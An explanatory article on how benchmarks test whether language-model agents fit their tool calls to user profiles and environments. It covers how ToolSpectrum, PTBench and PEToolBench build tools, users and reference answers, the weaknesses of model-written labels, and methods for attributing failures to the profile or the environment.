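# Measuring whether language-model agents personalise tool use to user profiles and environments: how the tests are built and how failures are attributed

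## What it means to personalise a tool call

Personalised tool use is a language-model agent's ability to fit its actions in software to its user and the current circumstances. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, often over several steps, such as searching a timetable, checking a calendar and paying for a seat. Two people who type the same request may need different calls, and researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a common way of scoring) to test whether agents make the right ones. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an ordinary agent as choosing each action based on the state of the task and its own accumulated context. A personalised agent also uses a representation of the user's preferences, so the same task can end differently for different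 users.

### One booking and the facts around it

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a ticket from Beijing to Shanghai for tomorrow." The agent needs a tool, here a program interface (API) that a travel app opens to other software. The tool schema describes the tool's name, purpose, parameters and permitted values. The agent uses this schema to write a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and values for its parameters. The call fails if it omits a required parameter, but it can omit optional ones. In this example, the origin, destination and date are required, while the mode of transport and seat class are optional.

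A user's request for a ticket can supply all the required values and still leave the mode of transport and the seat class open. With no other information, an agent could reasonably fill these in several ways. *ToolSpectrum* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of personalised tool use, uses ticket booking to show how facts outside the request narrow the choice. If the user prioritises a low price, the agent should pick economy class. If a thunderstorm makes flying unsafe, it should offer the train and explain why. If the user is a minor and the app's rules require a guardian's consent, it should hold off on the purchase and ask for that consent.

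The budget belongs in a user profile, an explicit record of facts about a user. ToolSpectrum's profiles hold demographic facts (gender, age, height, weight, profession, education and income), interests written in plain sentences, and habits with particular apps. The thunderstorm belongs to the environment, the circumstances outside the user that affect which call is right. Cheng and colleagues include the weather, date, time and location, the state of the network and the device, and the rules of each app. The guardian case involves both, because the age in the profile and the consent rule in the environment block the booking only in combination.

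The line between user profile and environment is partly a convention. ToolSpectrum classifies colour blindness and hearing impairment as device settings, which are part of the environment, although most people would call them facts about the user. This choice matters when comparing how well agents handle profiles with how well they handle environments.

### The task in formal terms

Cheng and colleagues write the task as a function:

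t = Model(I, P, E, T)

I is the user's instruction, P is the profile, E is the environment, and T is the set of available tools. P and E are each a list of attributes with their values. The output t consists of the app, the interface within the app, the required parameters and the optional parameters. The agent extracts the required parameters from the instruction and derives the optional ones from the profile and the environment. If the instruction violates the app's policy given the profile and the environment, the correct output is empty. With Ctrip, a Chinese travel app from ToolSpectrum's toolset, the output for the Beijing booking would be roughly as follows.

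| Fact beyond the request | App and interface | Required parameters | Optional parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight budget | Ctrip, bookTicket | Beijing, Shanghai, tomorrow | flight, economy class |
| Thunderstorm | Ctrip, bookTicket | Beijing, Shanghai, tomorrow | train |
| Minor without a guardian's consent | none | none | none |

Under this definition, the user and the circumstances can affect which app the agent opens, which interface it calls and which optional values it sets, but never a required value. The definition also requires slightly less than the example that motivates it, because an agent that returns nothing for the minor is correct whether or not it then asks for a guardian.

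Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs*, cut the task differently. Their benchmark, PTBench, rests on two definitions. They call one of them tool preference. Take two tools, t₁ and t₂, and two requests, q₁ and q₂, where either tool can serve either request. User u has a tool preference if

t₁ ≻ t₂ for (u, q₁), and t₂ ≻ t₁ for (u, q₂),

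where ≻ means "is preferred to". Huang and colleagues give the case of a shopper who buys expensive electronics from a platform with good maintenance services and cheap household goods from whichever platform delivers fastest. The formula is stricter than the everyday sense of the word, because the preference has to flip between requests. A traveller who books everything through one app has no tool preference in this sense, and an agent that had merely memorised each user's favourite app would get half of such a pair wrong.

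The other definition, the profile-dependent query, covers requests that leave out a value the call needs. Formally, the correct solution contains some value that is in the user's profile and not in the request. "Order me a hamburger from KFC" is the standard example: the user has named neither a delivery address nor a contact number, and the agent must get them from the profile. (Huang and colleagues also list the current time among the missing details, which is strictly a fact about the environment.)

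PTBench and ToolSpectrum use required parameters differently. In a sample case from PTBench, the user asks the agent to register an account, and the schema marks the username, password and email address as required. All three values come from the profile, whereas ToolSpectrum would have taken them from the instruction. A call can require a value whether or not that value depends on the user, so a score for "required parameters" measures different things in the two benchmarks.

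Taken literally, the definition of a profile-dependent query also has a gap, because it covers only values already recorded in the profile, such as an address. If the profile records only a low income, the agent has to infer economy class, and people could disagree about that inference in a way they could not about an address. Much of the difficulty in judging personalised calls comes from inferred values.

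Some benchmarks supply no written profile of preferences. *PEToolLLM* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent an interaction history, a record of the user's past requests and the tool calls that answered them. The model takes the request q, the tools T and the history H, and produces a tool t and its parameters p, written as (t, p) = LLM(q, T, H). The preference is inferred rather than stated, because the agent must work it out from the user's behaviour. Xu and colleagues add that the tools often do the same job, so the agent cannot tell from their functions what the user likes about them. It has to consider other attributes, such as ease of use or fit with other products. For example, a user who keeps turning to Google Scholar probably prefers Google Search to a rival search tool, because Scholar and Search belong to the same family of products.

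### One wrong call and its possible causes

A benchmark compares the agent's call with a reference call, which it counts as correct. This comparison can reveal a mismatch but not the reason for it. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an unemployed man of 40 with a monthly income below 3,000 asks for five units of toner. The agent places the order with Tmall, a shopping app known for high quality and high prices, and sorts the products by quality. The reference call uses Pinduoduo, a cheaper app, and sorts by price.

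The agent may have ignored the income line, which was one entry among many in a long prompt. It may have read the line but reasoned that a man with little money needs a product that lasts. Or it may not have understood the sorting parameter, and so failed to connect a small budget with the value "price". All three explanations would produce the same call and the same score. The same ambiguity applies to a business-class ticket for the traveller on a tight budget.

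These failures need different remedies. An agent that overlooks the profile needs a better way of finding what is relevant in it. An agent that cannot read the schema needs better tool skills, and more information about the user will not help. The most awkward case is an agent that weighs the profile differently from the reference call, because the reference call reflects somebody's judgement of what a poor man wants from a shop, and the agent's judgement might be better for some poor men.

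A personalisation error is a wrong call caused by missing, misreading or misapplying information about the user or the environment. A capability error is a wrong call the agent would also have made had the request spelled everything out. Attribution means deciding which step or input caused the failure. The two kinds of error can be hard to separate, because a request that spells out "sort by price" also gives the agent the word it needs, and may hide a poor grasp of what the parameter does. Cheng and colleagues put the toner order under a single heading, insufficient understanding of personalised features and optional parameters, which would fit any of the causes above. Later work tries to separate these causes. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, includes a condition that gives the agent the relevant preference, so the agent only has to apply it.

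### Where the tests came from

Early benchmarks of tool use had tools and requests but no particular user, so the right answer did not depend on who was asking. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 16,464 real interfaces from an online marketplace for a dataset called ToolBench, and tested whether a model could use them to complete instructions. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) built 73 working tools and 314 dialogues to test whether models could call a tool, find the right one and plan a sequence of calls.

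*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) adds a user to the test. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must serve the customer within the company's written rules. Some customers have preferences. One wants to return one item and exchange two others but, if only one of these is possible, to do whichever saves more money. But the preference is in the customer's script, the agent can learn it through conversation, and Yao and colleagues refined each script until only one outcome could be correct. Cheng and colleagues class τ-bench as a test with an environment and no profile. That is broadly fair, though the airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier, so a fact about the user already changes a parameter of the booking.

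Research on personalised text developed separately. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) gives models user profiles with multiple entries and tests them on seven tasks, three in classification and four in writing. The tasks include tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines in keeping with the user's past. None of them involves tools. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) still reports results on *LaMP*'s six public tasks.

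*Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) combined the two lines of work. A standing instruction is a lasting preference that the user states once, such as "If I'm looking for a flight, American Airlines is my go-to." Another instruction may depend on it, such as one to look for economy when flying American Airlines. Given a dialogue and a profile of such instructions, the model had to select the ones that applied and turn them into calls. The best method, with GPT-4, produced exactly the right calls in 46% of cases. This rose to 58.5% when Moghe and colleagues gave the model the applicable instructions. This is an early oracle condition, a rerun in which the agent receives information it would normally have to find. More than two fifths of the answers were still wrong, so for the models of that time, finding the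 right preferences was a smaller problem than turning them into correct calls.

Several benchmarks devoted to personalised tool use appeared in 2025. PEToolLLM came out in February, and ToolSpectrum and PTBench in May, each presented as the first of its kind. Given Moghe and colleagues' work two years earlier, those claims hold only under each group's own narrow definition of the task. *A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) describes a related benchmark, PersonalWAB, which pairs 1,000 user profiles and over 40,000 recorded web behaviours with web functions the agent can call. *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (2025) introduced another, ETAPP. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) explains that ETAPP gives separate scores for sound procedure, fit with the user and useful help beyond the request.

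In 2026 the tests moved from single tool calls towards tasks on a whole computer. *MyPCBench* (2026) spreads one person's data across the banking, travel, calendar and messaging apps of a desktop and gives the agent no ready-made profile or history. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) sets the same computer task for different users, which none of the earlier computer-use benchmarks in its comparison does.

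## Building the test cases: tools, users, environments and correct answers

A benchmark that tests whether an agent fits its tool calls to the user needs several tools that could do the job, facts that make one of them the better choice, and a record of which one that is. ToolSpectrum, PTBench and PEToolBench (which Xu and colleagues released with PEToolLLM) differ in how they provide each of these. Language models wrote much of the content in all three.

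### Tools that overlap

The designers need competing tools for the same task, because if only one app sells train tickets, an agent's choice of app shows nothing about how well it has understood the user.

Cheng and colleagues chose nine domains of everyday app use for ToolSpectrum: shopping, entertainment, travel, delivery, grocery, knowledge, news, health and finance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, drafted apps and interfaces with similar functions, which the researchers edited by hand to produce 23 apps and 42 interfaces. For shopping, an agent can choose between Temu, Amazon, Poizon, Vipshop and Xianyu, but delivery has a single app, so only the interface and its parameters can vary with the user there. The list of apps lacks Tmall and Pinduoduo, the two shops in the toner example, so it may not match the test cases exactly.

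For PTBench, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, to generate the tools. They started with five scenarios (shopping, takeaway food, entertainment, work and travel), and the model split each into narrower and narrower functions until it reached individual interfaces. This process does not produce competing tools by itself, so they added a level of competing platforms directly below the scenarios. Each scenario has three platforms with 24 interfaces each, for a total of 360 interfaces. Each platform also has a short description of its character, which links it to a user's tastes. In entertainment, for example, YouTube is associated with long videos and TikTok with short ones about daily life.

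PEToolBench covers 7,454 real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for program interfaces. Xu and colleagues first removed duplicates, outdated tools and tools with thin documentation. A language model then wrote two short descriptions of each remaining tool, one of its function and one of its other attributes. The researchers converted the function descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. They grouped the tools by these embeddings using DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters. They kept a group only if its tools belonged to the same category and had the same required and optional parameters and the same response structure.

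Requiring competing tools to accept the same input formats makes failures easier to attribute. Suppose a user prefers a flight-search tool that requires airport codes, and a rival tool accepts city names. An agent might choose the rival because the user typed a city. When both tools take the same inputs, the input format can't explain the choice, and the tools differ only in the attributes the user is supposed to care about.

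In each test case the agent chooses from ten tools. According to Xu and colleagues, these are the correct tool, every other tool with the same function, five tools that a retrieval program found, and random tools in the remaining places. Let t* be the correct tool, G its group and T the set of ten. If the agent picks tool t, the error type follows from where t lies:

- t is in G but is not t*: a preference mismatch, because the tool can do the job but the user does not favour it.
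- t is in T but not in G: a functionality mismatch, because the tool cannot do the job.
- t is not in T: a hallucination, because the agent has invented the tool.

This method sorts errors fairly cleanly without anyone having to read the agent's reasoning, but the boundary between preference and functionality mismatches is not always sharp. An agent that ignores the history and guesses among five equivalent tools will be wrong four times in five, and every miss will count as a preference mismatch even though the agent did not misread the history. An error outside the group can also start with a preference. If the history is full of Google products and the user asks for articles, an agent might give the history too much weight and choose a Google tool that cannot search for articles. A tool that does the same job with different parameters cannot belong to the group, so if the retrieval program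 adds it to the set of ten, choosing it would count as a functionality mismatch even though it works.

### Users

To create ToolSpectrum's initial user profiles, Cheng and colleagues sampled age, height and weight from normal distributions, and picked gender, profession, education and one of four income bands at random from lists. For interests and habits, they combined keywords at random and had GPT-4o turn them into sentences. For example, "cost-effectiveness" becomes a statement that the user likes cost-effective products and is very sensitive to price.

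Random draws produce some unlikely people, such as a school dropout of 20 with a very high income. GPT-4o therefore scored each profile from 1 to 10 for plausibility, and the researchers discarded those below 8 and reviewed the rest by hand. In the scoring prompt, Cheng and colleagues also told the model that people with incomes under 10,000 are less likely to buy high-quality goods often, and that people with incomes over 50,000 typically care more about quality. A low earner who saves up for things that last would tend to get a poor score and be discarded. The designers drew income and taste separately, which made them more or less independent, but the filter tends to make them agree. An agent that reads only the income can therefore often make the same call as one that reads the stated taste.

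Huang and colleagues worked backwards from the tools. They began with the platforms' characteristics and the tools' parameters, and a model merged related items step by step into broader features of a user. This bottom-up method ties each feature to something in the toolset. The next problem was variety. A model that writes one user at a time tends to repeat itself, and a model that writes all of them at once runs out of room. Huang and colleagues therefore filled in the tree from the top. At level l the model writes k_l different values under each value of the level above, so the number of distinct users is the product

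N = k₀ × k₁ × … × k_L.

For example, three levels with 4, 4 and 5 values combine into 80 users, and the model never writes more than five alternatives at once. PTBench also has 80 users, six of whom appear only in the test set.

The tree separates basic features, such as age and occupation, from hidden preferences, such as sensitivity to price. The agent under test sees the basic features but, instead of the preferences, gets a list of actions that a model wrote while playing the user. For a shopper on a budget, Huang and colleagues' examples are searching for hiking backpacks on Amazon and buying coffee from Walmart for $30, neither of which is strong evidence of thrift. They describe several checks on the reference calls but none on whether a person could infer the preference from the actions. Some failures may therefore occur because the actions give too little evidence for anyone to infer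 the preference.

PEToolBench defines each user only by a set of favourite tools, with no age, job or income. Xu and colleagues picked a group of equivalent tools at random and made one of them the favourite. They then looked for the five tools with the most similar attributes and discarded any whose function overlapped with a tool already chosen, so that each user has one favourite for each function. After several rounds of this search, a model wrote the user's history of requests and calls. The history takes one of three forms: favourites only, favourites and other tools with a "liked" or "disliked" rating, or both kinds of tool in time order, with the later ones preferred. The new request always calls for a favourite that is missing from the history, and the request must not name it. An agent therefore has to notice what the user's favourites have in common, because it cannot succeed by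 repeating an old choice.

### Environments

Only ToolSpectrum varies the environment systematically. Cheng and colleagues collected real weather data and chose their own ranges for the other conditions, such as time of day and battery level. They then sampled combinations of these values and wrote plain-language policies for each domain. One policy gives children shorter than 1.2 metres a discount on train tickets. A grocery policy advises people with a high body mass index against sugary and fatty food, so the agent must first calculate the index from height and weight.

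Unlike the profiles, the environments went through no further quality control. Cheng and colleagues considered it unnecessary because they had thought about how the features relate when sampling them. That is reasonable for snow and dates but riskier for policies, where one word can reverse the correct answer. In one published case, a 17-year-old student asks for a luxury watch worth more than $10,000, and the reference answer is an empty call. This fits an example in the paper's general description of policies, which bans under-18s from making such purchases without a parent's approval. But the paper's discussion of the case gives the age limit as 10, which is probably a slip. Under that limit, the student may buy her watch, and the agent that placed the order was right.

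### Where the correct answers come from

The three groups also differ in who decides what the user should get.

| Benchmark | Source of the correct tool | Automatic checks | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSpectrum | GPT-4o chooses it from the request, the profile or environment (or both) and the toolset | GPT-4o scores each call | Scores for 50 items in each domain |
| PTBench | A model chooses it with the hidden preferences in view | Rules for format and invented tools, then a model for the values | Every test item |
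| PEToolBench | The designers' procedure fixes it before the request exists | Filters on tools and groups | None described |

For ToolSpectrum, Cheng and colleagues compiled lists of products, addresses and payment methods by hand, and GPT-4o wrote requests around them. The required values are therefore reliable, because they were known from the start. The personalised part of the correct answers depends on GPT-4o's judgement. It was prompted to produce "the most reasonable tool invocation result", and to return an empty call if it judged that the request broke a policy.

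GPT-4o then scored each result from 1 to 10 on whether it met the user's need, fitted the profile and fitted the environment. The researchers dropped every item with an average below 8, which removed 21.8% of the data. Using the average is a weak safeguard because a call with scores of 10, 10 and 4 still passes, even if the 4 is for fit with the profile, the quality under test. People later scored 50 items from each domain, and the average was 8.7. The typical item looked sensible to these raters, but Cheng and colleagues do not report correcting or removing the ones that did not.

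In PTBench, the model that wrote the reference call had access to the hidden preferences, but the agent under test does not. Huang and colleagues then inspected all 1,083 test items by hand, but not the 7,096 training items. Their annotators also marked whether each parameter came from the query or the profile. When a user asks to register an account and refuses marketing emails, the refusal comes from the query and the email address from the profile. An agent that gets the refusal wrong has misread the request, while one that gets only the address wrong has failed to use the profile. The marks allow evaluators to make this distinction for each value in a call, but they do not separate values the agent can copy, such as an address, from those it has to infer.

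PEToolBench defines each user by the correct answer, so no model had to judge which tool would suit them. However, the label is correct only for an invented person whose tastes follow a similarity score between tool descriptions.

*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of these methods. A model turned real interaction records, stripped of private details, into ten user profiles. The model that wrote the reference calls saw the profile, and both a model and people checked the results. The agent under test sees only the history. Even with these checks, Yin and colleagues say that their reference is one good way to serve the user and that exact matching can penalise others. This caution applies more strongly to ToolSpectrum, whose references had lighter checks.

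No one has published an independent audit of the three benchmarks, so it is not known how often their reference answers are wrong, but reviews of ordinary tool-calling tests have found errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four well-known benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The causes included incorrect reference answers and overly rigid matching. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing between models for tool calls, describes errors in a set of 506 conversational cases. It used GPT-5 to flag suspicious references and a person to accept, reject or edit each correction, because even a few wrong labels can lower the scores of models that answered correctly.

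A better audit would check each part of the label separately. For *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing errors in tool calls, three reviewers checked 300 of 3,000 reference answers. They judged separately whether the call was needed, whether it went to the right tool and whether the request supported its argument values. Reviewers of a personalised benchmark would also need to judge whether this user would want the call, and they cannot confirm that with an invented user.

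### Circular labelling

GPT-4o wrote ToolSpectrum's reference calls, scored them for the filter, and was also one of the models tested, so agreement with the reference is partly agreement with GPT-4o. For example, if GPT-4o tends to choose low prices for low-income users, the reference calls will do the same and pass a filter that relies on GPT-4o's own scores. GPT-4o then gets a point for making that choice when tested, while a model that makes a different but defensible choice loses the point.

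Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this kind of self-bias in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts to translate, translated all the texts, and ranked the translations. The researchers compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank it got from the other two. Averaged over four languages, every model ranked itself first. The models also showed bias when they only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, but for all three it was smaller than when they did both.

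Translation differs considerably from tool calling, and the bias was strongest in languages that the models write poorly. Self-bias also doesn't always help the model that wrote the test. *Silencer* (2025), which studies models as benchmark writers, traces the bias to several causes and finds that some models do worse than expected on model-written tests. ToolSpectrum's own results are hard to reconcile with simple self-preference. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, yet it scored only 0.32 out of 1 on the choice of app when profile and environment both mattered. Differences in the prompts, the filter and the treatment of empty calls may all have contributed. But if a model given much the same facts cannot reproduce its own answers, some of those answers may have been close to arbitrary.

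PTBench has a milder version of the problem. GPT-4-turbo generated the data and in 2025 had the best overall score of the models without special training. However, it had access to the hidden preferences when it wrote the reference answers, and people checked the results, so the test did not simply repeat the generation task. PEToolBench used GPT-4o mini as its generator, and that model scored below the larger GPT-4o in the test. No model was used to decide which tool was correct, so the generator's biases could affect the answers only through the wording of the histories and requests.

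A simple remedy would be to have several unrelated models write the reference calls and keep only the cases where they agree. This would remove the advantage of any one model, but it would not correct assumptions that all of them share.

### When income stands in for taste

The most obvious shared assumption is that a demographic fact implies a preference. ToolSpectrum's reference answer for the unemployed man who orders toner sorts the products by price because of his income. The same assumption appears in the prompt used to filter the profiles, so it affected both which users were included in the benchmark and which answers counted as correct for them.

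The guess may be wrong for this particular man, although it is sensible for an average customer and many real shops act on it. Human raters do not solve the problem, because they are also guessing what he wants. High agreement between GPT-4o and the raters could mean only that their answers rest on the same assumptions about what poor people want.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models predict individuals, though with survey answers rather than tool calls. The researchers built a "twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the people and the twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Across participants, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was only about 0.20.

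They also measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, divided by the range of the scale. Full twins reached 0.748 and personas with only 14 demographic facts reached 0.746, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model with no personal information reached 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the real people. Hundreds of facts about each person's personality and economic preferences did little to shift the model's answers away from those it gave based on demographics. The extra facts did help the model rank people against one another, since the correlation for demographic personas was lower, at about 0.15.

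Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. If the pattern carries over to tool calls, model-written references would be least reliable for users like the man with the toner. Adding model-written detail to a profile may not help. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of how well models mimic individual survey respondents, cites earlier work in which bias grew as researchers added more model-written content to a persona.

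When correct answers are based on demographics, it is hard to tell whether an agent overlooked the profile or declined to stereotype. A designer can reduce this ambiguity by writing the preference into the profile or history, so that the correct answer does not depend on income alone. PTBench and PEToolBench come closer to this because their designers assigned each user's preferences before any model wrote the answer.

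### Why designers still invent their users

Xu and colleagues say they simulated histories because real records of people's tool use were lacking, and they acknowledge that this may make the data less authentic and reliable. Inventing users also protects privacy. *MyPCBench* uses a public fictional character so that its computer contains no real person's correspondence, but it tests only one persona. Some tests require the user to take part, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) says that recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat.

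Simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative, and gave more information at the start. If model-written requests also give more information at the start, they leave an agent less to work out than real requests would. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

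Some benchmarks use records of real behaviour, so they don't need a model to simulate what users would choose. *FingerTip 20K* (2025) has records from phone users who noted what they intended to do and what kind of place they were in. Each record includes the actions that followed and is linked to a profile with facts such as age, sex and occupation. *Me-Agent* (2026) extends this data into a test for 60 users in which requests omit the name of the app. For example, when a user says "I want to listen to music", the agent must work out from their past behaviour whether they mean NetEase Music or QQ Music.

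Real choices are also an imperfect standard because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, people often stay with familiar apps even when another would suit them better. A reference call taken from behaviour therefore records what the user would do, while ToolSpectrum's references are meant to record what would serve the user best. An agent could be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Recorded users also make failures harder to attribute, because the record shows only the one choice each person made. With an invented user, a designer can raise the user's income or move the same request to a stormy day, leave everything else alone, and see whether the call changes.

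## Separating the effect of the profile from that of the environment

Matched sets, whose test cases are identical except for one deliberately changed input, are the cleanest way to find out how much the profile and the environment each contribute to an agent's calls. For ToolSpectrum, Cheng and colleagues instead built three separate sets of test cases and drew their conclusions about profiles and environments by comparing scores between the sets.

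### ToolSpectrum's scores

The agent receives a request with a user profile in the profile set (450 items), with the circumstances in the environment set (220 items), and with both in the combined set (330 items). The researchers scored each call at four levels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the agent's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the reference answers that the agent returned. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, scored as follows.

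| Level | Profile set | Environment set | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Interface | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Required parameters | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Optional parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Cheng and colleagues published these results in July 2025, and the models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025. Yin and colleagues list ToolSpectrum among the forerunners of their own benchmark, but no one appears to have published ToolSpectrum scores for newer models. The results therefore describe only older models, though the questions they raise about test design still matter.

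Cheng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reason about the profile and the environment together. The app scores seem to support this, since GPT-4o chose the right app far less often when it had to consider both. The parameter scores fit this conclusion less well. Trouble combining the two should lower the optional-parameter scores most, since the required parameters come straight from the request, but GPT-4o's optional-parameter score fell only from 0.50 in the environment set to 0.45 in the combined set. o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had the same two parameter scores in both sets, while its app score fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, did slightly better on required parameters in the combined set (0.67, up from 0.63).

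The researchers also conclude that models do better at coarser levels, getting the app right more often than the parameters. That holds for the profile and environment sets, but in the combined set the order reverses for required parameters, which GPT-4o got right about twice as often as the app.

### Why the combined set may be harder

The sets differ in more than the information they give the agent. The profile set uses 158 profiles and the combined set 62, while the environment set uses 87 environments and the combined set 122. The average reference call has 1.31 optional parameters in the profile set, 6.79 in the environment set and 6.67 in the combined set. GPT-4o's similar optional-parameter scores on the profile set (0.52) and the environment set (0.50) therefore don't show that it uses profiles and environments equally well, because it had to find one or two values per call in the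 profile set and about seven in the environment set.

The strongest models also scored almost the same on app choice in the combined set. GPT-4o, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B and two DeepSeek models all scored between 0.30 and 0.32, although they ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 in the profile set. Model size made little difference to app choice either. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.26 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.22, while their required-parameter scores were 0.64 and 0.46. These similar scores suggest that many items have a reference answer that none of these models tends to give. If weak reasoning were the main problem, the better reasoners would be expected to score higher than the others.

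An empty call, which declines the request, could be such an answer. The agent sees both the user's age and the app's rules only in the combined set, so it can't tell in the other sets that a request breaks a rule because of who the user is. A model that always tries to help will get every such item wrong. If GPT-4o never declined a request and chose the right app for 80% of the items that needed one, empty calls would have to be the correct answer for 60% of the set to produce its score of 0.32, since 0.80 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.32.

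The interface scores fit this explanation. The shopping apps in ToolSpectrum share the same two interfaces, so an agent that picks the wrong shopping app can still get the interface right. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.49 for apps and 0.77 for interfaces in the profile set, so the scoring evidently credits a correct interface even when the app is wrong. In the combined set, the strong models' interface scores fell as far as their app scores. Unwanted calls would have this effect, because when the correct answer is to make no call, any call gets both the app and the interface wrong. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 of GPT-4o's errors and found that 31 were calls that a policy should have blocked.

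Other figures are evidence against this. Reference calls in the combined set have 2.78 required parameters on average, close to the averages for the profile set (3.05) and the environment set (2.55). If 60% of them were empty and counted as having none, the average would be little more than 1. Either empty calls are much rarer than that, or the average leaves them out. Cheng and colleagues give neither the number of empty reference calls nor the way F1 treats them, so refusals remain only a possible explanation. They describe their data as public, and counting the empty calls would largely settle the question. Unreliable reference answers could also lower every model's score.

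Experiments with the prompt do not separate the effect of the profile from that of the environment. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before answering raised its optional-parameter score in the environment set from 0.50 to 0.73, but its app score in the combined set only from 0.32 to 0.34. Adding worked examples left that app score at 0.32. GPT-4o improved noticeably on the combined set when the researchers first had it name the domain of the request and then gave it only that domain's tools, so some of the difficulty came from the long list of irrelevant tools.

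Even if refusals explained most of the drop, the researchers would be partly right, because the agent needs both the age and the rule to know that it should refuse. But a model might combine the two correctly and still place the order because its training favours doing what users ask, and better reasoning would not fix that.

### Calls with and without personal information

Cheng and colleagues also tested more directly whether personal information helps. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, each produced calls with and without it, and GPT-4o then picked the better call in each pair. Calls made with the information won more often for both models, and the benefit was larger for GPT-4o. This is the closest the paper comes to a matched set, because the comparison changes only the information given to the agent.

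People also judged 100 of the outputs, and their agreement with GPT-4o gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.85 means that the human raters and GPT-4o agreed on about 92 or 93 of the 100 outputs. GPT-4o was therefore a good substitute for them on this task.

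However, the published prompt gives the judge the toolset, the profile and the two calls, but not the environment, so its verdict cannot reflect, for example, that a train ticket spares the user a flight in a thunderstorm. The judge also has to name a winner even when the calls are equally good. Since the test adds or removes all the personal information at once, it cannot separate the effect of the profile from that of the environment.

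### The same request in four versions

To separate them, a designer can give the agent every request four times: with neither input, with the profile only, with the environment only, and with both. Let Y be the agent's success rate. The first subscript is 1 if the agent has the profile and the second is 1 if it has the environment, so Y₁₀ is the rate with the profile alone. Three quantities then summarise the results:

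Profile effect = ½ [(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)]

Environment effect = ½ [(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)]

Interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The profile's effect is the average of two gains in success rate, one from adding the profile without the environment and one from adding it with the environment. The environment's effect is calculated the same way. The interaction is the success rate with both inputs minus the rate the agent would reach if the gains from adding each input alone added up.

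In an invented example with 200 ticket requests, an agent succeeds if it makes the call that is right given all the facts. It succeeds in 30% of cases with neither the profile nor the environment, 55% with only the profile, 50% with only the environment and 60% with both. The profile effect is the average gain from adding the profile, without and with the environment, which is ½ (0.25 + 0.10) = 0.175. The environment effect, calculated the same way, is ½ (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.125. The interaction is 0.60 − 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.30 = −0.15, which means that success with both inputs is 15 points below the 75% expected if the separate gains of 25 and 20 points simply added together.

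Even a perfect agent can have a shortfall like this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has trouble combining the inputs. Suppose a tight budget and a thunderstorm both favour the train, and the agent would otherwise book a flight. Either fact is enough to make it choose the train, so its success rate is 0 with neither fact and 1 with either or both, and the interaction is −1. In the case of the minor without a guardian's consent, neither fact is enough alone, so the rate is 1 with both facts and 0 otherwise, and the interaction is +1. A perfect agent's interaction is zero only in particular cases, such as when the profile decides the seat class, the environment decides the mode of transport, and the scorer gives half credit for each. The designer should therefore work out what a perfect agent would score on each kind of request and compare the real agent with that.

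An interaction is also noisier than a single score because it combines four uncertain scores. With 200 independent requests in each version, the standard error of the interaction in the example would be about 0.07, so −0.15 would be only a little more than two standard errors from zero. Using the same 200 requests in every version usually reduces this error, because a request that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the others, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

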